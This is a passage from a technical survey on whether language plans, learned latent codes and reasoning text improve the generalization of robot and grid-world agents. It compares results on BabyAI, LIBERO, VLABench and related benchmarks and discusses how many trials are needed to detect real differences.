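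Here z̃ is the planner's vector and the zₖ are the entries. The executor never sees the instruction, so the code has to contain whatever the executor needs from it. The steps are unlabeled. The flat model had about the same number of parameters and the same pretrained text encoder, which rules out two of the rival explanations, model size and text pretraining. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

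| Test | Demonstrations | Flat | Learned codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, going to objects in sequence | 1,000 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| BabyAI, going to objects in sequence | 100,000 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| BabyAI, BossLevel | 1,000 | 44.5 | 49.1 |
| BabyAI, BossLevel | 10,000 | 60.1 | 58.0 |
| BabyAI, BossLevel | 100,000 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Robot arm, six familiar instructions | 50,000 | 15 | 40 |
| Robot arm, 15 new combinations | 50,000 | 13.3 | 20.9 |

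With few demonstrations, the codes improved the BossLevel score about as much as thought cloning did, although the thought cloning agent was trained on a million demonstrations and compared with a much stronger baseline. The gain from the codes disappeared as the number of demonstrations grew. With 1,000 demonstrations, about 77% of the BossLevel test instructions were new to the agent, compared with 51% at 100,000. Garg and colleagues describe the result on new combinations as nearly twice the flat score, but the result was 20.9% and the flat score 13.3%, a ratio of 1.6.

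Jiang, Wang and Lu (2025), in *Discrete Latent Plans via Semantic Skill Abstractions*, found that these codes don't always help. In a simulated kitchen with 509 human demonstrations of four subtasks each, LISA completed 0.7 subtasks per attempt and the flat model completed 1.4. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the long recordings made LISA's planner harder to train, which made good codes harder to learn. In their own method, LADS, a separate network derives the codes from short stretches of recorded movement, and the planner learns to predict which code comes next. LADS completed 2.25 subtasks on familiar instructions and 2.23 on new combinations of them.

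LADS also trains the codes for a whole recording to match its written instruction. On the robot-arm tasks with camera images, removing this step cut success from 52.5% to 6.2% on familiar instructions and from 24.0% to 1.1% on combined ones. Those recordings came from a robot moving at random, so the instructions were probably the only clue to which movements mattered. In the kitchen, where people had demonstrated deliberate actions, an agent that used learned vectors without this matching completed 1.9 familiar subtasks and 1.8 new ones, well above the flat model. Language can therefore help shape the codes even if the agent never produces any words, and how much it helps depends on how much can be learned from the movements alone.

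### Vectors in place of sentences

*From LLMs to Actions* (Shentu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared text with a learned vector as the link between a vision-language model and a robot policy. In its method, Latent Codes as Bridges, the model produces a special token, and the policy receives the model's internal state at that token instead of a text command. The strongest text version used the same model, fine-tuned to write exactly the commands the policy had learned to follow.

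The test used a simulated table of coloured blocks. On tasks such as pushing the block nearest a corner to another of the same shape, the text version did as well as a policy that received correct commands, and the vector version did at least as well. On long sorting tasks, the vector version beat the text version. But the vector version trained the planner and the policy together, while the text version kept the original policy, so the extra training may explain the gap. Shentu and colleagues also had to add a loss that kept each vector close to the encoding of the correct text command, so the vectors replaced the words at test time but still depended on them in training. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) reports a similar result, in which written reasoning barely improved performance and hidden vectors trained on reasoning text improved it much more.

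*CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) uses a text encoder to turn each step of the instruction into six codes. The parts of the policy that choose movements receive these codes instead of the words. On reworded instructions, CoBoVLA succeeded in 78.5% of episodes, compared with 36.5% for SmolVLA, a larger policy fine-tuned on the same set of paraphrases. The two policies differ throughout, but the gap was only about nine points on the original wording, where CoBoVLA scored 91.4% and SmolVLA, before any training on paraphrases, scored 82.8%. Replacing words with codes can therefore make it easier to carry out instructions that are worded in different ways. The encoder still has to understand the sentence, however. The robot succeeded 91% of the time when the encoder produced the right codes and 27% when it didn't.

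Text may also have little effect on an executor. *COMPASS* (2026) gives the same plan to the same robot policy as text, as a series of positions, or as a "task field" that checks each movement the policy proposes. With text, the robot failed all 15 trials on both tasks and drifted towards nearby distractors. The policy's weights were fixed, so text could work only if earlier training had taught the policy to follow such prompts, whereas the task field does not require that training.

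### When the scene already gives the answer

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as a Distribution*, explain why many comparisons would find no effect of a plan in any form. An explicit plan can change behaviour only if it contains information about the decision that the executor can't get from what it already sees. They measure this with

R = 1 − H(y | c) / ln m

where m is the number of possible decisions and H(y | c) is the average loss of a classifier that predicts the decision y from the executor's inputs c. Suppose a robot must choose between two cubes. If the classifier can only guess, H = ln 2 and R = 0, so a plan can matter. If it gives the right cube a probability of 0.9 every time, H = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and R ≈ 0.85, so a plan has little to add.

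The effect of a plan or command is how much more often the robot takes a cube when told to take it than when told to take the other one. When Cercola and colleagues changed only the demonstrations to lower R, the effect of selecting a plan rose from 0.19 to 0.65. With two cubes and the same executor, a plan vector had an effect of 0.54, while a command in words had an effect of 0.02. The executor grasped more reliably overall with words (50% against 33%), but the command barely changed which cube it took. However, the vector had a trained connection to the executor. Giving the text a similar connection ruined the robot's grasping, so the researchers have no equally trained text version to compare.

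Much of the evidence on robots comes from LIBERO, where R is often high. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a policy that scored 96.6% there with a learned code for each task, one point less than with real instructions. Arora and colleagues cite a tiny policy that looked up one of 40 task numbers and scored 95.8%. LIBERO is therefore a poor test of whether words help, since task numbers can replace the whole instruction.

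The form of an instruction matters more when a scene allows several tasks. In *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026), a policy succeeded 11.3% of the time without an instruction, 37.4% with a separate code for each instruction, and between 44.5% and about 55% with various pretrained text encoders. Sentences therefore raised success by 7 to 18 percentage points over codes. Each figure comes from one training run, and the gain again combines the effects of parts shared between instructions and pretrained knowledge of words.

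### A grid-world experiment

No study above compares a flat clone, arbitrary codes, codes with slots and English in otherwise identical agents. Such an experiment would be practical in a grid world like BabyAI, where a solver can supply any number of correct subgoals.

The world could have four types of movable object in six colours. Three verbs (go to, lift, push) would work on every object, which makes 72 subgoals, and there would be one more for opening doors of each colour. The training data would be 10,000 recordings, few enough that a flat clone would often fail. It would leave out 18 of the 72 subgoals but include every word. All agents would use the same small pretrained language model and have the same number of weights.

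| Agent | What comes between seeing and acting | Explanation if it matches English |
|---|---|---|
| Flat clone | Nothing | There is no gain to explain |
| Flat clone with an extra target | Nothing, but it learns to predict the English subgoals | The labels |
| Blank tokens | Three meaningless tokens | The computation |
| Step marker | A token that marks a new subgoal without naming it | The division into steps |
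| Arbitrary codes | A random string of three symbols for each subgoal | Knowing the plan |
| Slot codes | An invented symbol each for verb, colour and object | Shared parts |
| English | "Lift blue key" | – |

If several agents perform as well as the English one, the simplest of them is enough to explain the result. If none does, pretrained word knowledge is the likely cause. Executors that receive a subgoal would not see the mission, so they couldn't ignore the plan, but the other agents would have to see the mission. Each agent would get the same number of training updates and the same effort in choosing a learning rate, which thought cloning's comparison did not ensure.

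The last two agents need a pretrained model. To a network with random weights, "lift blue key" and "dax wug fep" are equivalent codes, so the two agents would learn equally well apart from chance. The agent that uses English can do better only because of what the model learned about the words in pretraining, or because the sentences have more varied wording or grammar than the slots. Training both agents from random weights as well would therefore be a useful check. If the agent that uses English still did better, some other part of the experiment would differ between the two.

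The test would use four splits: new mazes, the 18 missing subgoals, missions with more steps than any in training, and missions with unfamiliar synonyms such as "azure". Arbitrary codes would certainly fail on the missing subgoals, because neither the planner nor the executor has been trained on the strings for them. If these codes matched English on new mazes and longer missions, the gain there would come from having a plan, and parts shared between subgoals would matter only for recombination. If slot codes matched English everywhere except on synonyms, pretrained word knowledge would help only with new wording. If English led on all four splits, that would be the strongest evidence that the words made the difference. Each agent would also run with oracle plans, to show whether a difference arises in the planner or the executor.

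### How many trials are enough

Suppose one agent really succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials per agent, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. For 0.6 and 0.7 this gives 356. Detecting a gap between 60% and 65% would take 1,471, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

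Many robot studies run few trials. Belkhale and colleagues ran 80 trials per policy and measured success rates of 40% for RT-H and 25% for the flat policy. If those were the true rates, a study of that size would find a significant difference only about half the time. It would be unlikely to detect a difference between RT-H and the version with clusters, which scored almost as high. In *COMPASS*, text had zero successes in 15 trials, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%.

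The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, and if the correlation between them is ρ, then N trials with k attempts per task are worth only about

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten tasks, 36 attempts at each and ρ = 0.2, 360 trials are worth 45. If the claim is about new tasks in general, the task is the proper unit, and 360 tasks with one attempt each would be much better evidence. Testing both agents on the same tasks from the same starting positions recovers some precision. Arora and colleagues do this with a sign test, which counts only the episodes where one policy succeeded and the other failed. Cercola and colleagues calculate margins of error by resampling whole clusters of related episodes.

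More test episodes don't reduce the differences between training runs. In the grid-world experiment, each agent could be trained ten times and attempt 500 missions per split after each run, with a separate maze for every mission. If success rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of two points, ten runs per agent would be enough to detect a gap of about 2.5 points. With a standard deviation of five points, the smallest detectable gap would be more than six points, larger than thought cloning's lead over its flat clone.

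## On which kinds of new situation do language plans help?

The results of even a careful comparison of two agents apply only to the kinds of task it tested. Language plans have helped most clearly on tasks that are longer than the training tasks but made up of familiar steps. Results are mixed for new combinations of steps and for requests that require outside knowledge to understand. Robots trained on reasoning text have also performed better when the camera was moved or the starting position was different, although language would seem unlikely to help much with such changes.

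### Six kinds of change

| What changes | Example | What a plan could add |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | A mission takes 400 moves instead of 80 | A reminder of the current step |
| More parts | The agent has to move four objects in a set order | A division into steps it has practised |
| New combinations | The agent has laid wooden flooring and now has to lay iron flooring | Familiar words in a new arrangement |
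| New objects | A robot has to pick up its first screw | A name or location the executor can use |
| Indirect wording | "This table is too messy" | A direct command |
| New camera, lighting or layout | The camera stands further to the left | Perhaps the positions of objects |

These changes often occur together. A mission with more parts usually takes longer, so Hu and Clune's two measures of difficulty in thought cloning overlap. But the changes challenge different parts of the agent. A longer task requires the planner to keep choosing familiar subgoals correctly. With a new object, the planner may choose the right word, but the executor may not have learned it, as happened with the screw.

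### What LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus vary

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. In three groups of ten, the tasks within a group differ in only one way. In the Spatial group, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and the instruction identifies the right one by its location. In the Object group, every task involves a different object. In the Goal group, the objects and their arrangement stay the same and only the goal changes. The other 100 tasks, 90 short (LIBERO-90) and ten long, mix all three kinds of variation.

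The tasks were designed for studying robots that learn one task after another, but later studies mostly train a policy on a group of tasks and test it on the same ones. A high score on the Object group therefore doesn't show that a policy can handle new objects, because its training included all of them.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests policies on 10,030 variations of existing tasks, changing the layout of objects, the camera, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background and the image noise. OpenVLA-OFT, a policy derived from OpenVLA, succeeded 97.1% of the time under the original conditions. New background textures lowered this only to 92.4%, but a different camera viewpoint lowered it to 59.7% and a different starting position to 37.2%.

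Rewording the instruction lowered success to 81.5%, a smaller drop than most of the others. To test whether the policy understood the new wording, Fei and colleagues gave it an empty instruction, and it did about as well as before on the Object tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero and the robot tended to carry out the original task, which showed that the policy had coped with new wording mainly by ignoring it.

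### Scenes that give the task away

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on LIBERO without showing it any instructions. The table compares its success rates (%) with those of a policy that had instructions.

| Group | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the first three groups, each scene has only one task, so the policy can recognise the task from the image. The ten Goal tasks share a scene, so the image doesn't identify the task. A policy that guesses among them should succeed about 10% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate.

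Lian and colleagues express this limit in terms of information. For an image v, an instruction ℓ and an action a,

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other once the image is known. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. With one task per scene, it is zero, so the instruction can't change the best action.

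As Cercola and colleagues argued, the same limit applies to language plans. An improvement from training on plans in such scenes therefore isn't evidence that the robot understands language. LIBERO-Plus mostly keeps the link between scene and task, so it tests vision and movement better than it tests language.

A fair test of whether a policy uses language needs a scene in which several tasks are possible. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a small test on a real robot in which six tasks started from the same arrangement of four objects. The baseline policy made the same movement whatever the instruction and always failed. The paper's method succeeded 50% of the time with the standard instructions and 40% with unseen paraphrases.

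New instructions are also harder for policies to follow when the object from the training task is in view. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tested policies on new instructions in scenes with and without that object. Removing it raised their instruction-following score from 39.0% to 64.4%.

### VLABench's tracks

*VLABench*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, has 100 categories of task and more than 2,000 objects, and some of its instructions don't name the target. One asks for the fruit with a "heat-clearing" character, an idea from traditional Chinese medicine. Another hints at an apple through the saying about keeping the doctor away. If several kinds of fruit are on the table, the image alone doesn't show which one the person wants.

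In the standard VLABench setup, policies train on 500 recordings of each of ten basic tasks. The project's code page (OpenMOSS, *VLABench*, 2024) lists six test tracks: familiar conditions, new categories and examples of objects, targets described through common sense, complex instructions, new tasks, and new textures. Users choose the training and test tasks for the new-task track, so scores on it are hard to compare. None of the tracks specifically tests longer tasks.

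### Text about movement

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* describes the largest study of reasoning text for robots so far. The researchers labelled 978,743 recordings of robot activity from five datasets. The recordings total 2,592.5 hours and yielded 226.3 million training samples. More than three quarters of the recordings came from the AgiBot World dataset.

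A vision-language model wrote the goal and plan once for each recording, so they stayed the same from frame to frame. A program turned the arm's measured motion into phrases such as "move left 9 cm". Where the camera's position was known, the program calculated where the gripper would appear in the image, now and over the next few moments. An object detector drew boxes around objects in some frames.

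To find out which text helps, the researchers trained a model with about four billion weights to write selected fields and then an action in one sequence. The first row gives its average success rate on VLABench without reasoning text, and the other rows give the change from that rate in percentage points.

| Text before the action | Trained on VLABench only | First pretrained on Bridge | Pretrained, with reasoning dropout |
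|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Reasons | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Gripper's position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Gripper's coming path | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Boxes around objects | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Movement and reasons | +5.2 | +3.0 | +3.2 |
| Subtask, movement and path | +7.4 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
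| All fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Text about what to do did not help on its own, and the drops of about one point could be chance. Text about how to move helped, and adding the subtask and reasons to it seemed to help further. As in earlier embodied chain-of-thought, the movement text is a rough version of the action itself, which may explain part of the gain.

Pretraining made label errors more harmful. Coordinates in the large datasets can jump between frames that look almost the same, while VLABench's coordinates are more accurate because they come from replaying the simulator. With pretraining on Bridge, gripper positions and boxes lowered success by about six points. Reasoning dropout removed most of that loss.

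Without pretraining, the full text added exactly 8.2 points on each of the five tracks tested, from familiar conditions to common sense, which is strangely uniform. The scores are multiples of 0.2, which would fit 500 episodes per track, and gains measured on so few episodes would normally vary by two or three points. The average gain may be sound, but the gains on individual tracks are weak evidence about which kinds of new situation the text helps with.

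### When more reasoning data hurts

The researchers then gave the model that writes text before actions more pretraining data, using reasoning dropout throughout. Bridge alone raised its score under familiar VLABench conditions by 1.0 point. Adding three more datasets left that score 3.6 points below that of the model without pretraining, and the score on new categories 3.0 points below. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* attributes the drop to text and actions forming one sequence, so that an error in the text can spoil the action after it. But the extra datasets also brought in different robots and cameras, and the researchers ran no control that added the same recordings without text, so the mixture of robots may have caused some of the drop.

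The redesigned model, ERVLA, uses a separate network to generate movements from the vision-language model's internal state. It trains with reasoning text on about half of the examples and normally writes none at test time. During training, an extra branch proposes five blocks of actions and predicts how far each is from the demonstrator's actions. This encourages the vision-language model to represent information useful for movement. ERVLA improved steadily on LIBERO-Plus and VLABench as the researchers added reasoning data.

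The fairest comparison in the study is between ERVLA and a version trained without reasoning text but with the same method of learning actions. The table shows success rates on VLABench in percent.

| Track | Without reasoning | ERVLA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 52.6 | 69.7 | 17.1 |
| New categories | 34.8 | 47.0 | 12.2 |
| Common sense | 38.8 | 44.0 | 5.2 |
| Complex instructions | 44.2 | 58.0 | 13.8 |
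| New textures | 34.0 | 47.4 | 13.4 |

ERVLA's gain from learning to write about goals and movements was largest under familiar conditions and smallest on tasks that required common sense, where one might expect reasoning to matter most. The training evidently made ERVLA a better policy in general, but it did little to help the robot with questions such as which fruit has a heat-clearing character.

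On LIBERO-Plus, reasoning raised the average success rate from 70.8% to 86.9%. The largest gain, from 43.2% to 75.3%, was for new starting positions of the arm. These change the robot's body rather than the request, which suggests the text mainly taught the network about movement and position. Longer tasks gained 20.1 points, only slightly more than the 18.8 points for the Spatial tasks.

The extra branch mattered at least as much as the text. A version with reasoning but without the branch scored 61.9% on LIBERO-Plus, nine points below the version with the branch but no reasoning. Reasoning text therefore needs a suitable design, and when a study adds both at once, readers can't credit the whole gain to the text.

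### Nine pretrained models

Another experiment in the same study suggests that indirect wording may be a special case. The researchers trained nine vision-language models to produce actions, once without reasoning text and once with it. Averaging over the nine gives these changes on VLABench:

| Track | Average change in points | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | +1.5 | 7 of 9 |
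| New categories | +5.5 | 6 of 9 |
| Common sense | −1.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Complex instructions | +8.5 | 9 of 9 |
| New textures | +5.8 | 7 of 9 |

Reasoning helped most with complex instructions, on which all nine models improved. If reasoning made no difference, the chance of all nine improving would be 1 in 512. In this experiment, the gain was larger in most new situations than in familiar ones, unlike in ERVLA.

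The two weakest models got worse on four of the five tracks, while the strongest, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved on all of them. In driving, by contrast, Lin and colleagues found that reasoning helped the least trained model and hindered better ones. The results may differ because the driving models varied in how thoroughly they had learned to drive, whereas these nine varied in general ability with images and text. A model may need enough general ability to learn good reasoning, and then need the reasoning less once it has mastered the task.

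Scores also varied between tests. Without reasoning or pretraining, the four-billion-weight model scored 30.2% under familiar conditions in the test of separate fields and 38.2% in the test of nine models, although it produced actions the same way in both. This eight-point difference is as large as the gain from reasoning text in the first test.

### Distractors, indirect requests and long tasks on a real robot

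The researchers also compared ERVLA with the household robot policy π0.5 on 20 real tasks, divided into four tiers of five. The tasks involved putting things in drawers or clearing a table. Each policy had five trials per task, so each row of the table is based on only 25 trials. The progress score gives partial credit for steps such as opening the right drawer.

| Tier | π0.5, success % | ERVLA, success % | π0.5, progress % | ERVLA, progress % |
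|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 97 | 96 | 98 | 97 |
| Distracting objects | 45 | 44 | 57 | 58 |
| Indirect wording | 31 | 42 | 45 | 58 |
| Long tasks | 35 | 38 | 38 | 55 |

The policies were level on the first two tiers. ERVLA led by 11 points on requests such as "put away the object that is not a fruit", but that lead is smaller than its standard error of about 13 points. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take about 300 trials per policy. The paper averages over its two kinds of task without giving the raw counts for each, which would be useful because 31% of 25 trials isn't a whole number.

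More trials wouldn't show whether reasoning caused the lead, because ERVLA and π0.5 also have different networks, training data and ways of learning actions. π0.5 was also trained on subgoals in words, so it isn't a flat baseline. The version of ERVLA without reasoning would have been the right comparison, but the researchers tested it only in simulation.

Benchmark rankings have the same problem. On LIBERO-Plus, ERVLA scores 86.9%, just above the 85.5% it reports for π0.5. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a world action model, a kind of policy that builds on predicting how a scene will change, and it improves those predictions rather than reasoning text. A policy can therefore reach the same robustness in another way, so its rank is weak evidence of what reasoning contributed.

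### The main comparisons side by side

The table gives one comparison from each major study that reported figures for an agent without a language plan. The numbers are success rates in percent, except for win rates in the war game and F1 scores in driving. The tasks and baselines differ too much to compare gains between rows.

| Study | Test | Flat baseline | With language | Change | Writes at test time? |
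|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weir and colleagues | Longer building tasks | 6.0 | 57.9 | +51.9 | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | New war games | 41.2 | 57.9 | +16.7 | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues | Single household subtasks | 25 | 50 | +25 | Yes |
| Hu and Clune | New mazes | 91.2 | 96.2 | +5.0 | Yes |
| Mezghani and colleagues | New mazes | 73.6 | 85.2 | +11.6 | Yes |
| Ahn and colleagues | Freely worded kitchen requests | 0 | 74 | +74 | Yes |
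| Huang and colleagues | New tabletop tasks | 0 | 50 | +50 | Yes |
| Belkhale and colleagues | New objects | 55 | 65 | +10 | Yes |
| Zawalski and colleagues | New camera position | 30 | 64 | +34 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues (reasoning dropout) | Bridge tasks on a real arm | 50.5 | 77.5 | +27.0 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues (steerable policies) | Familiar and new objects | 51 | 85 | +34 | Yes |
| Yin and colleagues | Familiar LIBERO tasks | 92.7 | 96.8 | +4.1 | Yes |
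| Lin and colleagues | Driving, strongest model | 73.5 | 72.1 | −1.4 | Yes |
| Ishmam and Marino | New tasks on familiar websites | 18.5 | 37.7 | +19.2 | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | LIBERO-Plus | 67.6 | 72.9 | +5.3 | No |
| Ganai and colleagues | New target objects | 44 | 74 | +30 | No |
| *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* | New categories in VLABench | 34.8 | 47.0 | +12.2 | No |

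Some of the largest gains are measured against the weakest baselines, such as the flat policy in Ahn and colleagues' kitchen, which could not interpret most of the requests. Gains can also differ between tests in the same study. Weir and colleagues' agent gained 52 points on longer tasks but only about six when it had to place a familiar building on a new kind of ground, where it still failed 94% of the time.

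### Why thought cloning and ERVLA seem to disagree

Thought cloning's lead over its flat clone grew as missions became harder, whereas ERVLA's gain was largest under familiar conditions. Part of this difference comes from measuring success in percentage points. The flat clone already completed 91.2% of ordinary missions, so no method could have added more than 8.8 points. Thought cloning completed 96.2%, which multiplied the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by about 2.4. The same factor would raise a success rate of 50% to 71%. A constant advantage in odds can therefore look much bigger in percentage points when missions are hard enough for the flat clone to fail often.

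This doesn't explain ERVLA's pattern, because the version without reasoning had plenty of room to improve on every track. Reasoning multiplied its odds of success by about 2.1 under familiar conditions, 1.7 for new categories and 1.2 for common sense, so the benefit was also smaller in those new situations when measured by odds.

The two studies also tested different kinds of change. Thought cloning's harder missions were longer or had more parts, but all their words and objects were familiar, so the planner could keep writing subgoals it knew and the executor could carry them out. VLABench's tracks change the objects, the wording or the appearance of the scene, and a robot that doesn't recognise an object gains little from dividing the task into steps. Thought cloning also writes a thought at every step, which can help it keep track of a long mission. ERVLA normally writes nothing while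 it acts, so it benefits only from what it learned from the text in training.

If length is the important difference, robots that write should gain more on longer tasks. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) reports this pattern for a policy that alternates between written reasoning and predicted images. On the single-step task of hanging up a cup, the full policy and its reduced versions all succeeded 90% of the time. On long tasks, the full policy beat the versions with only text or only images by 25 to 40 points. But leaving out a stage of pretraining on actions also lowered success rates more on harder tasks, from 5 points for the cup to 50 for assembling an equation from pieces. A gap that widens with difficulty can come from better movement as well as better plans.
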